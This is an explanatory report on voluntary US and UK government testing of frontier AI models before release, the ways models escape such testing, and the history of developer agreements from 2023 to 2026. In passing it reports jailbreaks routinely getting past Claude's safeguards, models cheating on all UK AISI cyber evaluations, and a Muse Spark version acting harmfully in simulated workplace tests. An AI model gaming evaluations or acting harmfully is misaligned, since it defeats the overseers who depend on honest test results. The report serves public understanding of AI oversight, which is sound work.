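# AI developers and model releases that fall outside voluntary government testing

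## What government testing before release is, and how a model can miss it

In a pre-deployment test, a government body evaluates an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it to the public. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government body that evaluates AI models. Both concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The tests are meant to give early warning, so that if a new model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, the government has some time to prepare and the developer has some time to fix weaknesses.

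Government testing before release is voluntary, and many models reach users without it. Some come from companies that have no agreement with a tester, or from countries whose companies do not give models to the US or UK government for testing. Others come from companies that signed an agreement years ago.

### How a test works

The developer first gives evaluators access to the model. Commercial models have safeguards, which are training and filters that make them refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to write an attack program, evaluators learn little about whether it could. Developers therefore frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of the American tester. Experts from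 other agencies may take part, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2024, describes the next steps. The institute's evaluators looked at four things: how much a model helps with misuse (above all chemical, biological and cyber attacks), how it affects people and society, how well it carries out long sequences of actions without a human, and how strong its safeguards are. The cheapest method is a set of questions. A second language model grades the answers against rubrics written by experts, and the institute calibrates that grader against human scores. Evaluators can also give the model software tools and a task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time trying to draw harmful help out of the model.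 Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's assistance with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and expensive, but they measure how much difference the model makes to a person attempting the task, which the question sets only approximate.

Hacking tests now include attacks on whole simulated networks. In spring 2026 the British institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. Ball and Frazier (2026) estimate in *Kicking the Tires* that the same attack would take a human 20 hours. In December two OpenAI models completed an attack on the simulated network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research (AFP, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

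Time is short, particularly before a release, so the institute divided its 2024 pilot into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, evaluators spend another one to two weeks on manual work, which includes trying new ways of attacking the safeguards. A large jump in capability calls for full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which take several more weeks. Ball and Frazier suggest that companies might agree to a testing period two or three weeks before general release. By the institute's figures, that would leave time for the automated tier and perhaps the manual one, but not for the deepest tier, which is meant for the most alarming models.

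The testers then send their findings to the developer. The findings may include specific attacks that got past the safeguards, and the developer can block those attacks before launch. The developer still decides whether to release the model.

These tests do not certify that a model is safe, and the institute said explicitly in 2024 that the science was too young for that. Users may later find better prompts, add tools or retrain the model, and so uncover abilities that evaluators missed. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes the capability it measures, and that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A low score shows that the evaluators did not draw out the ability with the time and budget they had, so it is weaker evidence than a high score achieved without cheating.

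### Where the test falls in a model's life

A developer first trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Once a version works well enough, the company's staff can start using it for programming, research and other work. This stage is called internal deployment, and it can last any length of time. In some cases, the developer then gives selected partners access. Public release follows, through an app or an interface for programmers. Some developers also publish the weights, at release or later, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. After release, developers issue updates, which range from small corrections to new versions with markedly different abilities.

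Government testing usually takes place shortly before public release, when the developer has a nearly finished version to hand over. By then, employees and outside partners may already have been using the model for some time.

Those stages can be widely separated, as they were for Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided against a public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company gave access to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. Outside organisations were therefore using the model, and government evaluations were under way, while it had no public release date.

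The British institute recognised early on that testing a model only once was a compromise. *Early lessons* proposed testing at intervals throughout a model's life: when a system in training overtakes the best existing one, when a developer makes a significant update or connects new tools, and when outsiders discover new ways to get more out of a released model. It called this more sophisticated than the institute's practice at the time, which was to test before release and monitor some models afterwards.

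### The testers in December 2026

The US government body that tests AI models was first called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as announced in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

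CAISI and CAISSI are the same agency. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI was until recently called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, supports this. It lists a CAISI assessment from the summer among the centre's news and describes the centre's role in almost the same words that NIST used for CAISI in May. The name probably changed because of a September executive order in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

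Under either name, CAISI's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses foreign AI systems, including possible hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. A March presentation (NIST, 2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including the adoption of American AI and competition with China. The list does not name testing before release, although "secure deployment" could well include it.

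The centre is small for such a list. The Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent director. One had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House, and the Associated Press later found that staff had been asked to report informally to an office there. Critics fear that these changes will bring political influence over the findings, while others expect them to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In June a House committee approved a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

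The public can also learn less from CAISI than before. The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on particular AI systems. The centre did release a draft guide for public comment on 24 November, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but the guide covers how to run evaluations and does not replace the missing results for named models.

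Britain's tester opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and described its brief as assessing new models before and after deployment. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, usually abbreviated to UK AISI. The institute describes itself on its own site as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government's main website lists it under the Cabinet Office. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

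UK AISI's remit has been broad from the beginning. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* covered both open-source systems and those that developers keep under their own control. In a statement to the UK Parliament on the institute's 2025 change of name, a minister called for scrutiny of all models, whatever their jurisdiction. Both countries' testers are therefore allowed to examine foreign and downloadable models, but they have no way to get one before release if the developer does not offer it.

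Other governments, including Australia's, have their own institutes. Several work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare evaluation methods.

### Five ways to miss a test

The simplest way for a model to miss government testing is for its developer to have no testing agreement. It is doubtful that the US president could impose one. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required testing under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry in a national emergency, but Trump rescinded the order in 2025. The act lets the government prioritise its own contracts, subsidise critical goods and gather information from firms, and Ball and Frazier argue that forcing a company to disclose a model does not fit easily under any of these powers. They favour a voluntary scheme and think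 companies have good reason to join, since skipping federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks would damage a company's reputation. That reasoning applies more strongly to large companies with a reputation in Washington than to small or new developers. Even the large companies joined gradually, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signing their current agreements with CAISI in May 2026.

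The US government has even less access to foreign developers' models before release. A Chinese company has little reason to give an unreleased model to the US Commerce Department, especially since CAISI, the office that would test it, also searches adversaries' systems for backdoors. CAISI can still test a model after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

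GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Open weights are a separate gap in testing, because American companies publish them too and the June 2026 executive order on federal review of frontier models excludes such models. A developer could let a government test the weights before publishing them. Otherwise, the testers get the model on the same day as everyone else. Anyone could download DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, an open-weight model that NIST says CAISI evaluated in April 2026. Findings that come after release are also less useful for open-weight models. A company can quickly add a safeguard to a model it runs on its own servers, but not to copies that other people have already downloaded.

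A model can also miss testing as a point release, which is a new version of an existing model that the developer presents as an increment rather than a new generation. The developer chooses the version number, which is a poor guide to how much has changed. UK AISI's 2024 list of changes that might call for a fresh test included some that need no new model, such as web search, a longer memory for text, or a service that lets customers retrain the model.

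Finally, a company may use a model only internally. If it plans no public release, there is no release date around which to schedule a test. Government testers do see some unreleased models. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had evaluated state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased, though it did not name them. The company decides whether a tester sees a model at this stage.

These gaps overlap, and the last two can occur even with the most cooperative companies. Each test covers only one version of one model, even though the agreement is with the whole company. As NIST describes them, the agreements make testing possible but do not say that every model must be tested, so a company that has signed one can release a tested model in the spring and an untested successor in the summer. Even the tested version may differ from the one that users get. In November 2025, UK AISI published results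 for a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, meaning a copy saved at one moment in development. If a developer keeps training a model or changes its safeguards after the snapshot, the results are for a model that is similar but not identical to the released one.

NIST counted more than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026, but its agreements provide for assessments both before and after release, and the total does not separate the two or show how many different models were involved. Documented tests are firmer evidence. These are pre-deployment tests that a developer or tester has publicly confirmed for a named model, such as the joint British and American evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Developers often confirm a test in the model's system card, which reports its evaluations and safeguards at release. Counting documented tests gives a minimum, since a government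 may test a model and never mention it, and CAISI's recent silence has made that minimum less informative.

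## The first pledges and the first tests, November 2023 to December 2024

Britain secured its first promises of access to AI models before it had an institute to test them. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced the deal in June as a commitment to "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. The two sides had negotiated that wording but not the technical details of the access.

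Officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine the models more deeply than they could by chatting with them. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then want the same, and officials dropped the request once they saw that a chat interface was enough for their planned tests. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch the testing, and some researchers feared that it might adjust the model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests, and the testers agreed to type in nothing classified. Testers would ask a model for help with a harmless virus to learn whether it could give someone the same kind of help with a dangerous one.

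### The Bletchley statement

In November 2023 Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On its second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met representatives of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. In the chair's statement from the meeting, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks.

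The statement also calls for tests before and after deployment. Developers have a responsibility to test their own models, and governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries", working with other governments where appropriate. No company promises to give any government a model, and the statement sets no deadline, minimum period of access or penalty. It ends with a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice.

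The British government described the statement in stronger terms. It wrote in its summary, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), that the countries and companies had agreed to collaborate on testing, though in the statement they only recognise the importance of doing so. Its press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, announced a "ground-breaking plan". Sunak spoke of a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release, and told a press conference that the companies at the summit had granted Britain "privileged access" to their technology. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported the remark and added that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

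### Who had given access by April 2024

In late April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a summary of the article in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it.

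Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that the company was American and should only have to comply with American regulations. Other people at the companies mentioned the risks of leaking intellectual property and slowing releases. The newsletter includes no reply from OpenAI.

Meta's argument has some support in the Bletchley statement, which gives the leading role to the government of the country where a model is developed. But in practice Meta had no tester, because the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, did not sign its first testing agreements until August, and Meta was not a party to them.

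It is harder to say whether the three companies had broken a promise. The Center for AI Safety took the episode as a strong signal that companies will not keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers of the newsletter disputed this in the comments. One suspected that the supposed agreement was only the Bletchley session on testing, which contained no specific commitments. Another thought there had probably been a verbal or handshake agreement, and that the companies had violated its spirit but no concrete written commitment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release, which goes further than the published text. The charge seems stronger against OpenAI and Anthropic, which had accepted the "early or priority access" wording in 2023, than against Meta,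 whose chief executive was not among the three at the Downing Street meeting. Even that wording is loose enough that a company could claim to have met it by giving the institute access on launch day.

UK AISI released its first test results on 20 May 2024 but identified the five models only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that it was not known which models these were or whether they were the latest versions. The first model name from the early British tests emerged in January 2025, when TIME reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. Two of them said that the test had found no significant new risks. Google launched the model in early 2024, so this may well be the access that Politico said Google DeepMind had given.

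### The Seoul commitments

The next summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company now known as Z.ai. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was not among the 16.

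These commitments are more detailed than the Bletchley statement, but most of the detail concerns what each company does itself. The signatories promised to assess their models' risks before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and in the extreme not to deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below the thresholds. Governments come in at four points, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents:

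- Risk assessments should consider results from outside evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by the company's home government.
- The company should set its risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate".
- Information too sensitive to publish should still go to trusted actors, again including the home government "as appropriate".
- The company will explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models.

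A company could therefore keep all of these commitments without showing a government an unreleased model, as long as it explained that no government was involved. The commitments also do not specify what information a government should receive. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses that question.

A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain had the most active tester, but almost none of the companies it wanted to test were based there. Of the 16 signatories, only Google DeepMind is based in Britain, and it belongs to an American company. Zhipu.ai's home government is China's, so the text gave neither the British nor the American institute any particular claim on its models.

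Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access, and a spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### The first confirmed test and the American agreements

Anthropic changed its practice within two months of Politico's report. When it launched the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, it disclosed that UK AISI had tested a near-final model and shared the results with the American institute. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute before today’s launch* called the disclosure "a rare move". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the launch, quoted Anthropic's account and argued that UK AISI had probably received only shallow access, since Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. It added that testers with shallow access could easily miss dangerous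 abilities that users would find later.

On 29 August the US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under each agreement, the institute was to "receive access to major new models" before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements, which were memoranda of understanding, as not legally binding. The announcement does not define a "major" new model, so it is unclear who decides whether an upgrade counts. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

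No other developer had announced an agreement with the American institute by the end of 2024. Those without one included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, all of which had attended Bletchley and signed at Seoul. Google's DeepMind division had been the first to give the British institute early access, but it had no agreement with the institute in Google's own country.

### The two joint tests

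The American and British institutes published two joint tests before the end of 2024, one for each developer that had signed an agreement. The first covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The developers confirmed both tests at release, in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024).

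The institutes ran separate tests and compared findings. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks to find and fix faults in their own prompts and software, then ran the full set. For hacking and programming tasks, they ran the model as an agent. Their software sent the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and added the result to the next message. This continued until the model finished or reached the step limit.

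The figures below come from the two technical reports, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on Claude and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on o1, and from the summaries on NIST's website. Brackets show the best score among the comparison models, all of which were already public. For the hacking tests, the percentage is the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
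|---|---|---|
| Version tested | A pre-release version | An early version with faults in tool use and without all the safeguards planned for release |
| Length of access | "A limited period", no number of days given | "A limited period", no number of days given |
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Results published | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Domains | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
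| US hacking test, 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK hacking test, "technical non-expert" tasks | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK hacking test, "apprentice" tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US test of improving AI models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK software engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

An "apprentice" task requires the skills of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the American test of how well an agent can improve AI models, 0% means the agent made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human result.

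Neither model was far ahead of what the public could already use. o1 did best in the American hacking test, where it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved and three more in cryptography. In biology, the American institute gave both models multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, which test ordinary research skills rather than knowledge of biological weapons. Claude did worse than human experts on planning DNA cloning, on laboratory protocols and on reading scientific figures. With software tools, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute also tested biology, one of the most sensitive subjects, but withheld its findings both times.

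The most worrying finding was that both institutes could get past Claude's safeguards. The American institute did so in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British institute also used jailbreaks of its own and found that testers could routinely get around the safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Both institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the launch, but TIME reported that the British institute often does not disclose whether companies have acted on its findings. The o1 exercise did not include a safeguard test.

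The testers repeated that their results did not certify a model as safe, and warned that a later version might score differently. This mattered in the o1 test, because the model often made errors when it called tools or formatted its answers. The testers adjusted their software to help it recover, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* acknowledged that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests. UK AISI added that it had too little time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Its hacking tests also contained few tasks above apprentice level, so they could not have measured expert skills well.

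Small differences between the scores mean little. The upgraded Claude was the subject of the first report and a comparison model in the o1 report, and its results changed within a month. On the American hacking test its score rose from 32.5% to 35%, a difference of one challenge out of 40. On the British apprentice tasks it rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13. The o1 report also gives two different scores for o1 on the apprentice tasks, 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. The table uses the lower figure, which also appears on NIST's website.

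The scores are now out of date. o1 ranked first of 86 models at its release and 124th of 248 by mid-2026, according to *o1* (2026), a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks on average in early 2024 and 50% by the time of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), according to that report.

### What the public could not see

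The biggest omission in the two reports is how long the testers had access to the models. If the American institute first got Claude under the agreement of 29 August, it had less than eight weeks before the October launch, and possibly only days. The public saw the results four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's, too late for early customers to use them when deciding whether to adopt the models.

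Both joint tests involved the two companies that had signed with the American institute. By the end of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed at least three pre-deployment tests, including the British test in June. Two of them were on versions of the same model. Governments ran many more tests in total. UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*), but TIME could establish only that at least three of them were tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

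The models that the institutes never saw are even harder to count. Neither institute published a list of releases it had missed, and companies had no duty to announce that they had skipped a test. If Politico was right about Meta, for instance, UK AISI had no early access to Llama 3, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2024. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that no one is required to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to give UK AISI early access.

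Without such a record, even simple facts are uncertain. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described that decision as the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. According to Politico, UK AISI had already been left out of pre-release testing of Claude 3.

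## American developers that joined late or stayed outside, 2025 to 2026

At the beginning of 2025, only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced agreements to show new models to the American institute. Google, Meta and xAI each released a major model that year without such an agreement. All three had signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised to explain how, if at all, governments took part in assessing their models.

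### Three releases in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025. The public could already use it, but Google cited its experimental status as the reason for not yet publishing a model card (Google's name for a system card). Google published a six-page card on 16 April that contained little about outside testing. It later told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release.

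In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed schedule, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

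Google's reply was probably right about testing, because the Seoul text does not oblige a company to let a government test a model before release. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on disclosure. Google had promised to explain governments' role, but people used the model for weeks before the company published even a short model card. The late test is also hard to reconcile with the "early or priority access" that Google DeepMind agreed to give in 2023 and apparently gave for Gemini Ultra.

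Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. The model card described Meta's own tests, which covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child safety. There is no documented government test of either model before its release.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Researchers at rival companies criticised the omission in public, and xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Grok 4 has no documented pre-deployment test either. Of the three models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro is known to have reached a government tester at all around the time of its release, and British testers received it no earlier than the public did.

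### British access without American access

Google's relations with UK AISI improved again later that year. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it said it had given UK AISI early access, and in December the two signed a memorandum on safety research. Google still had no announced testing agreement with CAISI. It had worked with UK AISI for about two years before it signed a comparable agreement in the United States.

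Meta and xAI had no similar record in Britain.

The US government put little pressure on any of these developers in 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that building, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the future, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. CAISI changed substantially at the start of Trump's term, and observers expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development. It kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In July 2025 the administration pledged to work with technology companies to vet their models for national security risks, but CAISI didn't announce an agreement with another developer until nearly ten months later.

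### Mythos Preview and the change in Washington

Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Axios describes it as the first model to cause panic in Washington. By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. The order would set up a working group of officials and technology executives to design the process. One option was a formal government review, but some officials preferred that the government see each model first without the power to block it.

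Meanwhile, the White House's cyber office was drafting a separate framework that would require the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments could use them. A White House official called talk of executive orders speculation, but Trump signed one on 2 June.

The change was especially abrupt for Anthropic. About two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. After Mythos, the White House began writing guidance that would let agencies get around that designation and use Anthropic's new models.

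Mythos seems to have been a turning point, but it was not the only cause of the new testing agreements. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) links the agreements to officials' alarm at the model and also describes them as fulfilling the July 2025 pledge. So the government had already decided in principle to test more companies' models, and Mythos probably sped this up. According to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's capabilities, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to one company.

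Sources at the leading developers told Axios that the companies were cooperating to avoid harsher measures and to get AI tools to network defenders more quickly. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. Two of the three already had testing agreements, and the third signed one about a week later.

Officials needed new agreements in case the next model with abilities similar to Mythos came from a company that had never signed. They could examine Mythos, the model that caused the alarm, without a new agreement because its developer had signed in 2024.

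### The agreements of 5 May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover both testing and research. According to NIST, experts from other agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

In the same announcement, CAISI said that its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI reflected the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing". Neither statement specifies which terms changed. The 2024 agreements provided for access to "major new models", and widening or narrowing that phrase in the new versions would change which models they cover.

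Microsoft called the partnership necessary for building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft also signed a parallel agreement with UK AISI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The three companies signed their agreements late. Google signed 20 months after Anthropic and OpenAI, and more than 13 months after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI signed almost ten months after releasing Grok 4.

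### Meta and Muse Spark

Meta was not among the companies that signed in May, although it had returned to the frontier a month earlier. It released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, after nine months of rebuilding how it develops AI. Meta said the model matched Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. It also called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder" towards larger models, according to Fortune (2026). An agreement signed after April would therefore still cover the models that Meta expected to be its most capable.

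In June the Trump administration pressed Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review, according to a New York Times story relayed in Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). The story, which cited four people familiar with the confidential request, described Meta as the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models with the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, noted that the account rested on the newspaper's reporting and that Meta had not confirmed what the emails said. But Meta told Reuters that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon, which at least confirms that the two sides were negotiating.

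The reviews were voluntary, but Meta had reason to take the request seriously. Earlier that month the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security. Meta could have concluded that refusing was risky because the government was willing to intervene, but also that a testing agreement did not protect a company from such an order.

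It is unclear whether Meta later signed a testing agreement. Meanwhile, it released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and 1.2 on 5 August, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), and 1.3 on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). These versions came out about four weeks apart, and a government review under the June executive order can take slightly longer than that, up to 30 days.

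### What Meta's own tests found

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) suggests what a government tester could have examined. Meta calls a model "high risk" if its capabilities could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Before safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 was at that level for chemical and biological risks, as the first Muse Spark had been, and Meta could not rule out the same level for hacking. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced both risks to "moderate or lower" and released the model on that basis.

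The table shows some of Meta's results, in percentages, for the first two versions and three competitors. A higher score on the first five tests means a more capable model, and a lower score on the last two means a safer one. A dash means Meta gave no result.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking challenges from competitions | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 | – |
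| CyberGym: known flaws in real software | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 | – |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks in several stages | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 | – |
| VCT: practical problems in virology | 49.7 | 52.0 | 52.1 | – | 44.6 |
| ProtocolQA: laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 88.0 | 78.2 | – | 88.9 |
| StrongREJECT: share of jailbreaks that succeed | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 51.0 |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful acts in simulated work | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 |

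From its first version, Muse Spark was about as capable in biology as its American competitors. It was clearly worse at hacking, especially at multi-stage attacks, where even version 1.1 almost always failed. Someone planning a cyberattack in July 2026 would have found GPT-5.5 more useful, and its developer had signed a testing agreement. Meta's absence is therefore less serious for hacking than the word "holdout" suggests, but this reasoning does not apply to biology.

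The safeguard results are more worrying. A quarter of the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT worked on the April model, compared with one in 200 on its successor. The April model also behaved harmfully in almost half of the simulated workplace tests. Meta evidently knew how to fix both problems, since it largely did so within three months. A government test of the safeguards in March, like the 2024 test of Claude, might have led Meta to make some of the improvements sooner.

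The April figures may overstate the danger, for two reasons. Meta's figures for version 1.1 are for the model alone, without the additional filters in Meta's products. If the April figures also exclude those filters, fewer attacks would have worked on the version people used. And the first Muse Spark refused at least 98% of the dangerous requests in two tests on biological and chemical topics, so its weakness against general jailbreaks may not have extended to the most dangerous subjects.

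Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the April Muse Spark on both safety tests, although Google had far more experience with government testers. A testing agreement lets the government look for weaknesses, but the developer still has to fix them.

Meta could have arranged a government test without much extra work. It had a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark 1.1, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse requests. Developers often give CAISI this kind of version. Meta also let a small group of outside users try the model before launch. When Meta explained its decision to release the model, it described its own framework and this limited release but mentioned no government tester.

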